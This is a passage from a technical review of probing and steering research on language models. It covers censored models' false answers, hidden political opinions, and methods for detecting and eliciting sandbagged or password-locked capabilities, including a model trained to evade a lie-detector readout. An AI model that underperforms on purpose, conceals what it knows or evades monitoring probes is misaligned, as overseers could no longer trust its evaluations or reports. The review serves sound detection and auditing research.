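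### Associations without a true value

A probe that predicts a model's answers doesn't necessarily recover facts. Many of the attributes, such as a country's attractiveness, have no true value, and Shrivastava and Holtzman state that they neither have nor endorse correct values for any of them. Even where a true value exists, as for infant mortality, they compared the probe's prediction with the model's answer rather than with the true value.

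The probe may not even have found a separate representation of each attribute. If a model's answers about IQ, homicide and life expectancy all follow its impression of how rich a country is, a probe that reads only wealth could predict all three. A partial correlation can test for this by removing the influence of a third variable z from the correlation between x and y:

r(x, y given z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) r(y, z)] / √{[1 − r(x, z)²] [1 − r(y, z)²]}

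Suppose the predictions correlate with the IQ answers at 0.80, and both correlate with national income at 0.85. The partial correlation controlling for income would be (0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²), or about 0.28, so most of the apparent success would come from income. Shrivastava and Holtzman do not report this partial correlation.

They did test whether the decoded numbers agree with a different kind of answer. They had the models compare pairs, for example by naming which of two countries has greater income inequality. For each type of entity they sampled 15,000 pairs, again from runs that bypassed refusal, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every entity i a score sᵢ such that

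P(i ranks above j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

An occupation that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of the comparisons between them. In the larger Gemma model, the rank correlation between these scores and the probe's predictions exceeded 0.7 for both an occupation's average IQ and its share of women.

Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the model actively uses the information the probe decodes, but their result shows only that the model answers two kinds of question consistently. Given that consistency, a probe that predicts the first kind of answer will tend to agree with the second, whichever part of the hidden state the model relies on. Shrivastava and Holtzman did not change the decoded value to see whether the comparisons changed too.

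### False answers about censored subjects

Models can also be tested on politically censored questions, which do have true answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, two Chinese models that often make false claims about subjects such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Each model also sometimes answers the same questions correctly, so it has at least some of the relevant knowledge.

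The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. Because they scored a refusal higher than a falsehood when selecting questions, the test favours questions that the model answers falsely over those it declines to answer.

To establish the correct facts, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and split them into single claims. They kept claims that appeared in at least three answers and that another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged to be correct. This gave over 1,500 facts, for instance that police detained Liu Xiaobo in late 2008 for his role in the manifesto Charter 08. Gemini then gave each response from the censored models an overall honesty score from 0 to 100 and marked whether it stated, omitted or contradicted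 each fact. A claim therefore counts as true if two other models agree on it, which is a reasonable standard for well-documented events but may be less reliable for disputed details.

The table shows results for single responses under several methods of eliciting honesty. A response counts as a falsehood if it contradicts at least one listed fact.

| Method | 32B: honesty score | 32B: facts stated | 32B: responses with a falsehood | 8B: honesty score | 8B: facts stated | 8B: responses with a falsehood |
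|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 45% | 37% | 17 | 14% | 45% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 52 | 57% | 35% | 20 | 17% | 36% |
| Sixteen earlier questions with truthful answers | 66 | 72% | 21% | 26 | 34% | 48% |
| Plain document without a chat template | 63 | 54% | 17% | 35 | 29% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty | 52 | 55% | 33% | 40 | 52% | 37% |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 60 | 62% | 25% | 26 | 23% | 46% |
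| GPT-4.1-mini, for reference | 94 | 82% | 4% | 94 | 82% | 4% |

None of the examples or training data concerned the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the models themselves. Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten responses to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. The 8B model revealed 26% of the facts without help and 73% after fine-tuning. The 32B model revealed 69% without help, so a user who asked repeatedly could get much of what any one answer left out.

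Some of these methods may have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Filling the context with unrelated conversations also improved the 32B model's answers, and so did fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions and replies. Two of the methods also worked on much larger models. With the plain document, the honesty score of DeepSeek-R1-0528 rose from 15 to 83.

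Casademunt and colleagues did not test the base versions, so the cause of the falsehoods is less certain than the word "censored" suggests. The models could have learned official accounts from pretraining text, along with the facts that contradict them. The improvement without a chat template points to post-training. But the plain document also described a censored reply and prompted the model for an unbiased one, so the missing template may not explain the whole gain.

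### Asking the model to judge its own answer

Casademunt and colleagues also compared ways of detecting a false response after the model had given it. They counted a response as truthful if its honesty score was above 50 and it stated more than half of the facts without contradicting any. They counted a response as untruthful if it scored 50 or below and stated at most half of the facts, whether or not it contradicted any, so an answer that was only evasive could count as untruthful.

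The researchers trained linear probes on 306 pairs of identical statements. In each pair, the user had told the model to give accurate information in one case and false information in the other. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. For comparison, they showed the censored model its own response as if another model had written it and asked whether the response was accurate.

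| Model and detector | Untruthful responses flagged | Truthful responses flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, probe | 86% | 43% | 71% |
| 32B, model judging its response as another's | 81% | 8% | 86% |
| 32B response, GPT-4.1-mini judging | 90% | 6% | 92% |
| 8B, probe | 69% | 3% | 83% |
| 8B, model judging its response as another's | 96% | 29% | 83% |
| 8B response, GPT-4.1-mini judging | 99% | 6% | 96% |

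Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of untruthful responses that a detector flags and the share of truthful ones that it passes. The probe was clearly worse than asking the 32B model and about equal to asking the 8B model. But the results of asking depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked the 8B model directly whether its last response contained inaccuracies, it answered yes after 21% of untruthful responses and 52% of truthful ones, which is worse than guessing.

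Casademunt and colleagues take the probes' success as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. The probes' scores on other data cast doubt on this. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the probes separated true from false answers with an AUC of only 0.61 for the 32B model and 0.53 for the 8B model. On the ten questions set aside for tuning, both AUCs were about 0.55. A probe that barely distinguishes true from false answers elsewhere may be responding to other features of censored answers, such as evasive or official-sounding language. Even a probe that detected falsehoods well would not reveal the fact missing from a censored answer.

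### Political opinions behind neutral text

Post-training can also remove opinions from a model's answers. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would". The base model often continued in a partisan voice, while the Instruct model listed several points of view. Most of the political prompts have no true completion, so post-training may have hidden a tendency to take sides rather than a correct answer.

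Tam measured this tendency with a direction from an earlier study, in which a probe learned to separate tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. The probe's AUC on tweets was 0.935. Across the 84 prompts, scores on this direction ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model (standard deviation 0.235) and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the Instruct model (standard deviation 0.07).

This compression is hard to interpret because the earlier study trained the probe only on the Instruct model. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores therefore cannot be read as partisan. The Instruct model's replies all resemble each other in style, so its states may also vary less along unrelated directions, but Tam reports no control for this. The probe's direction seems to mix politics with style. On 83 of the prompts, the feature that contributed most to the Instruct model's score responded to formal,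 numbered text, which was more common in the Republican tweets.

Tam trained a sparse autoencoder on the tweets and identified five features with recognisable political content, including attacks on Joe Biden and advocacy of progressive laws. These features were occasionally active in the base model but never in the Instruct model. However, the autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest of its 32,768 features for each input and sets the rest to zero. A political feature may therefore be zero because other features were stronger, even if the political content remained. The features were also rare in the base model, where one of them was active on prompts about breakfast and buying a car.

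In the last experiment, Tam added single features to the hidden state at layer 18 while the models generated text. Adding the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them neutrally. Because the partisan score moved equally in both models, Tam concludes that alignment training left the representation in place but stopped partisan features from affecting the text.

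Neither half of this conclusion is secure. Adding a fixed vector to any hidden state changes its score on a fixed direction by the same amount, so the equal shifts would occur even in a model without any political knowledge. The path also cannot be completely cut, since Tam's earlier study changed the Instruct model's stance by steering along the full partisan direction. The single features may have failed because they moved the score too little. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature moved it by 1.46, compared with 12 for the full direction.

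### A recognition test for concealed answers

The Concealed Information Test, a method from forensic psychology, presents a suspect with the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts it to multiple-choice questions. The readout takes the hidden state x at the last token of each option, so it reads the model's response to the options and not its preparation of an answer. The direction is a difference in means, taken within each question that the model answers correctly:

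w = average of (x_correct − mean of x_wrong)

For a new question, the option with the highest product x·w counts as the one the model recognises. Dingeto describes the method as needing no labelled set of truths, but computing w requires knowing which of the model's answers are correct for a small set of questions. Ten questions were enough in one model.

The test requires questions that the model certainly knows, so Dingeto repeated each question with its options in every rotation and counted it as known only if the model was right every time. A model that always chose B would be right in only one rotation out of four. Questions that the model got wrong in any rotation count as unknown and provide a baseline for how often the readout finds the correct option when the model does not reliably know it.

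Dingeto first instructed eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. The readout recovered the correct option in 70% to 87% of cases. On questions the models could not answer, it found the correct option 28% to 40% of the time, where chance is 25%. Dingeto also trained a version of Gemma 2 9B to underperform on purpose, a behaviour called sandbagging. On that model, the readout found the correct option 85% of the time when the model was concealing the answer and 30% of the time when it did not know the answer. Accuracy was even higher on two models that other researchers had artificially locked.

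There is some evidence that Gemma uses the direction. When Dingeto added it to the hidden states of a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The effect is modest, and other information presumably contributes to the choice.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

A wrong answer from a sandbagging model looks the same as one from a model that never knew. To separate them, Dingeto compares the score of the recognised option with that of the option the model chose:

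D = highest x·w − (x·w of the chosen option)

Suppose the four options score 0.4, 2.1, 0.6 and 0.3. If the model chooses the first, D is 1.7, which suggests concealment. If it chooses the second, D is 0. When the model does not know the answer, the scores might be 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, and D would be 0.2 if it chose the first.

In the sandbagging model, D distinguished concealed answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.72. A detector using only the model's output probabilities reached 0.65, and one using only the text of the options reached 0.52, so the wording of the questions explains little of the result. An AUC of 0.72 is still too low to judge a single answer reliably. On the two locked models, the readout scored 0.89 and 0.85, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for output probabilities.

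Another control used models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a subject. After Gemma unlearned hazardous science and security topics, the readout's accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. In a separate run that targeted only cybersecurity, accuracy on that subject fell to 34%. Accuracy also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry, although Dingeto describes the effect as specific to the subject.

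Low accuracy after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The method Dingeto used on Gemma disrupts hidden states on the chosen subject, and the readout depends on those states. Dingeto notes that light fine-tuning can bring back some of the removed knowledge.

Another of Dingeto's experiments shows directly that the readout can miss knowledge a model still has. A model trained both to sandbag and to evade the readout still answered 71% of questions correctly when given its secret trigger. Without the trigger, the readout found the correct option 34% of the time, about the same as for questions the model didn't know the answers to. Dingeto had earlier reported that a fixed direction could still read answers from this model, but withdrew the claim because accuracy was 68% on the questions used to fit the direction and 37% on others.

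### What the four designs can establish

| Study | Was the true answer known? | Was a base model measured? | Did the readout beat asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and Holtzman | No; the labels were the models' own answers | Yes, with partial transfer | Not tested; the probe learned to reproduce answers |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Yes, from facts that two other models agreed on | No | No; worse in one model and equal in the other |
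| Tam | No; most prompts ask for opinions | Yes, but with a direction learned from the Instruct model | Not tested |
| Dingeto | Yes, from multiple-choice answer keys | No; the "base model" is the chat model before modification | Not tested directly; better than output probabilities in two of three locked or sandbagging models |

None of these studies shows that ordinary post-training concealed a fact the base model would have stated. Some measured base models and others used questions with true answers, but none did both. Dingeto comes closest to showing that a model conceals facts it knows, although the concealment is artificial, because the same model answers correctly before its instructions or training change.

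Direct questioning was hard to improve on in the censored models because their censorship depended heavily on how the researchers framed the question. A probe should be more useful when the model's outputs reveal less. In one of Dingeto's experiments, a detector based on output probabilities separated concealed from honest answers with an AUC of 0.99 when Gemma gave its wrong answers with low confidence, but only 0.68 when it gave them with high confidence. The internal readout's AUC stayed near 0.95 throughout.

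## Steering the model to give the answer its hidden states encode

Steering changes a model's hidden states during a run. It tests whether a model that answers wrongly can be made to use the right answer that a probe finds in those states. Villuri and colleagues only reset an output threshold, whereas steering alters the computation that produces the scores. Steering also differs from the method of Chen and colleagues, who switched off the attention heads that carry a user's opinion, because it usually pushes the hidden states towards the right answer or towards truthfulness in general.

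### Adding a direction and counting the damage

Steering takes four steps:

1. Compute a direction v of length 1 from labelled examples. It may be a difference in means or the weights of a trained probe.
2. Choose the layers, the token positions and the strength α, using questions that will not appear in the test.
3. Run the model and replace each chosen hidden state h with h′ = h + αv. To remove a direction instead of adding it, use h′ = h − (h·v)v.
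4. Score the model's answers to the same questions with and without steering, counting both the errors repaired and the correct answers broken.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 120 right. After steering, the invented results are:

| | Right after steering | Wrong after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Right before (120) | 105 | 15 |
| Wrong before (80) | 20 | 60 |

Steering repairs 20 answers and introduces 15 new errors, a net gain of 5 that raises accuracy from 60% to 62.5%. If steering were equally likely to repair an answer and to break one, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time, so this result is no evidence that the direction helps. A researcher who reported only the repairs could still claim to have corrected 25% of the errors.

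Any change to the hidden states can flip an answer that was nearly tied with another, so steering needs the same random control as patching. Ideally, the control disturbs the model on unrelated text as much as the steering does.

### An early success on common misconceptions

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) steered LLaMA-7B and two chat models made from it, Alpaca and Vicuna, using TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions target common misconceptions. In LLaMA-7B, a probe was about 40 points more accurate than the model's written answers. However, the two accuracies were measured on different tasks. The probe judged single answers as true or false, so guessing would have made it right about half the time.

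They trained a probe on the output of every attention head and selected the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. At every generated token, they shifted the output x of each selected head:

x′ = x + ασv

Here v is the head's difference-in-means direction, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along v. The chosen value, α = 15, shifts the head's output by 15 standard deviations, far outside its normal range, so a change in the answers does not show that the model ordinarily uses this direction when answering.

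TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a true answer. The main score is therefore the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Model | True | True × informative | True option ranked first in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca, steered | 66.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6% | 74.0% | 38.9% |

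Steering also made the models less helpful. The share of informative answers (the second column divided by the first) fell from about 93% to 84% in Vicuna and from 99% to 98% in Alpaca. Stronger steering made LLaMA-7B reply "I have no comment" more often, and beyond a certain strength the combined score fell.

Steering doubled Alpaca's score on written answers but raised its multiple-choice accuracy by only 4 points. Much of the gain on written answers may therefore come from a change in the kind of reply the model writes, with little change in how it ranks true statements against false ones.

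Unsteered LLaMA-7B, a base model, scored 30.5% on the combined measure, almost the same as Alpaca. Instruction tuning therefore probably did not cause most of Alpaca's errors. Worked examples in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's score to 49.5%, and steering fitted on a similarly small set of questions raised it to 43.5%. Using both raised it to 51.4%.

The directions learned from TruthfulQA also helped a little on other datasets. When LLaMA-7B chose between a true answer and a plausible false one, steering raised its accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

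### Matching the model's choice to the probe's

Li and colleagues shifted the model's activations in the same direction for every question. On a multiple-choice test, the right answer may be A on one question and C on the next, so in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) calculated a separate correction for each question. They trained two linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose.

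Each probe gives every option a score. If k is the list of scores from the knowledge probe and p the list from the prediction probe, the correction is

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

where the columns of W are the weights of the prediction probe. This is the smallest change to h that makes the prediction probe's scores equal k. In an invented case with one option, let h = (1, 3) and W = (2, 0), so p is 2. If k is 5, the correction adds 1.5 to the first number and leaves the second alone. The prediction probe then gives 5.

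The table shows accuracy for two post-trained models. BBQ tests for social bias, and GSM8K consists of maths word problems, here presented as multiple choice with four options. The corrected figures are the best of three versions of the method, which changed one, three or six layers, so they slightly overstate how well it works.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: own answers | Llama: corrected | Llama: knowledge probe | Qwen2.5 7B: own answers | Qwen: corrected | Qwen: knowledge probe |
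|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| BBQ, age | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| BBQ, religion | 67.6% | 76.5% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 49.6% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 54.7% | – | 54.9% | 65.2% | – | 65.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.0% | – | 85.2% | 90.9% | – | 90.9% |

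On TruthfulQA, the correction closed 86% of the gap between Llama's answers and the knowledge probe, but only 25% for Qwen. On the last two tests, which cover ordinary knowledge, the probe detected almost no knowledge missing from the models' answers.

The gaps were largest where a probe could do well by favoring or avoiding one kind of answer. The right answer to about half of the BBQ questions is "undetermined". Llama chose it in 13% to 27% of cases, and the knowledge probe chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe can gain many points by choosing "undetermined" more often, whether or not the hidden state contains the answer to a particular question. On TruthfulQA, the probe may have learned to avoid options that sound like popular beliefs.

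On GSM8K, the question format affected Qwen's accuracy far more than the correction did. Qwen solved 91.6% of the problems when it could write a free answer and 47.8% when it had to pick an option immediately. Letting it write out a solution recovered most of the ability missing from its multiple-choice answers.

Probes trained on one test often failed on another. The successful transfers were between tests that require similar skills, such as from TruthfulQA to the BBQ questions on age, where agreement between the model and the knowledge probe rose by 5.7 points. Park and colleagues also took corrections learned from multiple-choice questions and applied them to Qwen's free-form answers. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K.

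### Missed dangers in patients' messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report much less success on a medical task. The models read 400 patient messages and case descriptions and had to recommend what to do in each case. A hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, was present in 144 of the cases. Qwen2.5 7B recommended urgent action for 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%), but a linear probe on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

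Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but they calculated it by subtracting a detection rate from an AUC. AUC measures how well cases are ranked, so a model that rarely raises an alarm could rank every case perfectly and still detect only 45% of hazards. Comparing accuracy is fairer. Qwen handled 281 of the 400 cases correctly, or 70%, and the probe classified 96% correctly, a difference of 26 points.

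Even this figure exaggerates the gap, because the scoring software searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice in the third person. With a better scoring rule, Qwen's detection rate rose to 72.9%, so about half of the apparent misses were scoring errors.

The probe may also have needed little medical knowledge. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A score based only on who wrote the text would have an AUC of 0.83. The probe reached 0.964 at the first layer, before the network had done much processing, which suggests that most of the signal came from word choice.

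The researchers tried four ways of making the models act on hazards, one with Steerling-8B and three with Qwen. Steerling-8B is built to pass its computation through thousands of labelled medical concepts that users can adjust.

| Intervention | Missed hazards repaired | Detected hazards broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts suppressed | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling, random concepts suppressed | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
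| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

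The strong pushes along the fitted directions did better than the random push at strength 5, but the best of them left 76% of the misses uncorrected. These counts leave out the 256 harmless cases, so a push that made Qwen recommend urgent action for everyone would correct every miss and break nothing in this table. The researchers also computed the directions from the same hazards they tested them on, so the gain on new cases could be smaller.

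Basu and colleagues found that changing the autoencoder's hazard features altered no hazard decisions in Qwen, and they attribute this to later layers that compensate for the change. That explanation is doubtful because, in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, passing hidden states through an autoencoder changed the answer probabilities even when no features were reset. Changing random features in Qwen also altered no decisions, so the intervention may have been too weak or faulty.

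### Why a good probe can be a poor lever

The direction that best separates right answers from wrong ones can include components that later layers don't use. In the earlier example, the probe subtracts the second of two numbers to cancel noise in the first, so its direction is (0.71, −0.71). If later layers use only the first number, a push of length 1 along this direction raises that number by 0.71, while a push of the same length along the difference in means, (1, 0), raises it by 1. Pushing along the probe's direction also lowers the second number, which may disturb something else.

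Li and colleagues found that steering LLaMA-7B along the difference in means raised its combined TruthfulQA score from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's weights and 31.2% for a random direction. The difference in means also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more than the other directions did, so part of its advantage may come from stronger steering.

To remove this ambiguity, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions at strengths that changed predictions on neutral sentences equally. They tested three post-trained models with a family of directions,

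v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean states of the two classes and Σ measures how states vary within each class. With a small λ, the formula corrects for this variation, as a good probe does. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference in means.

The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But steering worked best along directions closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the margin between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference in means. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, so a probe's direction is sometimes adequate for steering.

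*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) supports the same explanation with a different test, which restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later computation. Median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially. Ordinary probes had therefore gained a little accuracy from directions that barely affect the output. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) gives a similar warning about probes that predict whether a chain of reasoning will reach the right answer.

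Steering along a direction can also fail because the direction does not affect the output layer's choice between two answers. The gap between the answers' scores changes only when the final hidden state moves along the difference between their columns in the unembedding matrix. A push perpendicular to that difference cannot change which answer leads, however strong it is, if later layers pass it along unchanged. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports concepts of this kind, which were present in the hidden states but had no effect on the answer when researchers steered along them. A push in a middle layer can still work if later layers convert it into a form that the output layer uses.

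### Recognising a question that has no answer

Sometimes the right response is to decline to answer. One informal experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 3,400 questions, some of them unanswerable because they were hypothetical, contradictory or about the future. A probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27.4% of the answerable ones. Whether it abstained therefore had little to do with the distinction the probe detected.

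The experiment did not include steering. The probe may also have detected something easier than whether a question can be answered. The answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets, while other people deliberately wrote the unanswerable ones, so differences in style or subject could explain much of the 97.4%.

Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards abstaining, using questions about obscure facts from the PopQA dataset. They sampled five more answers to each question. They called an error uncertain if the same wrong answer appeared in at most two samples and confident if it appeared in at least four, provided no sample was correct. The table shows the change in abstention, in percentage points.

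| Questions and direction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, "unknown" direction | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors, "unknown" direction | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers, "unknown" direction | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Steering therefore turned many hesitant errors into abstentions but left most of the confident errors, which users are least likely to notice, unchanged.

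The researchers also examined errors where at least one of the five samples was correct, meaning the model could produce the right answer. Steering corrected 11% of these errors in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models, while a random direction corrected 6% in Llama and 6% and 9% in the others. The comparison used only 33 to 71 questions per model, and the steering direction pointed towards "unknown" rather than the right answer, so the results are weak evidence of how well a direction fitted to correctness would recover such answers.

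### Models with a hidden ability that researchers can verify

Models deliberately trained to underperform, like Dingeto's, are useful for testing steering because researchers can measure how much ability it should recover. A password-locked model performs fully only when the prompt contains a password, so steering should recover the difference between its performance with and without the password.

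Early results favoured fine-tuning over steering. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Greenblatt and colleagues had recovered most of the hidden performance by fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) later compared several methods and found that fine-tuning worked but adding a steering direction failed.

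In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) dispute the second finding. They set the hidden state's position along a direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a fixed amount. On multiple-choice science questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy in eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, and random changes recovered about 0%. Their method also recovered 99% and 94% in two of Hofstätter and colleagues' models, but only 44% in a third.

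The two results are compatible because the interventions differed. In one model that Le and colleagues examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the hidden state had moved about 60% of the way to its honest position, then rose sharply. A smaller push has almost no effect, even in the right direction. Failure to steer a model at one strength is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

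The method needs examples of the same model answering honestly, and a direction learned from a model told to underperform did not work on one trained to underperform. It also failed on models with an additional defence that disrupts their hidden states whenever the password is absent. On one such model, the method appeared to recover 89% of lost accuracy when researchers looked only at the answer letter. When the model wrote freely, the recovery was 35% and much of the text was incoherent.

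*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) tested a more realistic situation, in which evaluators did not know which models were hiding an ability. One team prepared two underperforming models and three harmless ones, some with odd habits meant to mislead. Another team had 160 hours of work to find the underperforming models without training any of the five. It found one, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

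Probes for deception flagged one underperforming model, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as frequent double negatives. Training on a single correct demonstration restored every underperforming model to full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better for removing underperformance than for detecting it. Five models and one team of evaluators are too few to estimate error rates, but the outcome shows how much it helped researchers in the earlier experiments to know in advance which model was hiding something.

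### Where a repaired answer comes from

When researchers fit a direction on correct answers, some of the improvement may come from the labels. How much depends on whether the correction varies between questions. A fixed direction applies the same correction to every question, so it cannot contain the capital of Australia, the author of a novel and the boiling point of a metal. If steering along it makes the model produce all three, the answers must have come from the model. A fixed direction can still instil a general habit, such as caution, and that habit alone raises the score on a test that rewards caution.

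Park and colleagues' correction varies with the question, so its success is harder to interpret. The knowledge probe picks an option, and the correction makes the model choose it. If the probe had learned from its training labels that options containing "always" are usually false, the correction would make the model's answers follow this rule. Accuracy would then rise even if the model had never represented which option was right.

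Steering is harder when a model always underperforms, because researchers have no honest hidden states from which to compute a direction. *Activation Flow* (2026) uses correct labels to construct substitutes for them. The method needs no password, but a higher score requires stronger evidence that the ability came from the model rather than the labels, such as gains on new questions about subjects the labels did not cover.

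Random noise avoids this problem because it contains no information about correct answers. Tice and colleagues added noise to models' parameters and compared the highest resulting accuracy with the initial accuracy. On questions about hazardous knowledge, a password-locked Mistral 7B reached 3.12 times its initial accuracy without the password and 1.01 times with it. But Le and colleagues found that noise recovered at most 3% of the lost accuracy in their eleven models.

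A large ratio can also mislead, because a model that deliberately gets 90% of four-option questions wrong would become 2.5 times as accurate if noise reduced it to guessing. To provide evidence of hidden knowledge, an intervention must therefore raise accuracy well above chance, and above what the same intervention achieves in a model known to lack the knowledge.

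## Judging whether encoded knowledge is usable capability

Steering makes some models give the answers that probes find in them and fails on others, so a successful probe does not show that a model could give the answer. That conclusion needs four things to be true:

1. The hidden states contain information about the right answer.
2. The model's later layers use that information.
3. The information is enough for the model to produce the answer, and not only to recognise it.
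4. Someone can bring the answer out, ideally with an ordinary request.

Held-out topics and control tasks can establish that the information is there. The other claims need different experiments.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Belinkov explains in *Probing Classifiers* why a probe cannot show that a model uses the information it encodes. Training a probe does not involve the model's own task, so the probe's accuracy measures only what someone could extract from the hidden states. In an experiment Belinkov cites, probes could learn to predict a linguistic property from models' representations even though the models had been trained on data in which that property could not help with the task.

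Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test for use: delete the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They applied it to BERT, an older language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as each word's part of speech.
2. Remove the probe's directions from the hidden states, and repeat with new probes until none does better than always guessing the most common label.
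3. Let BERT predict words from the altered states and measure the loss of accuracy.
4. Remove the same number of random directions and compare the losses.

Another control is to supply the deleted property as an explicit label and retrain the later layers. If accuracy returns, the missing property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
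|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes identified where phrases start with accuracy far above the 59% that always guessing the same answer would give. Deleting this information did not hurt BERT's predictions in the runs shown in the table, where BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was masked, the same deletion lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for a random deletion, so BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries.

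Deletion can also remove too much. To delete information about 45 parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues removed 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties, and for two of them random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion. A more precise method, which removes one direction per class, lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT therefore does use parts of speech, but much of the original 82-point fall probably came from deleting other information.

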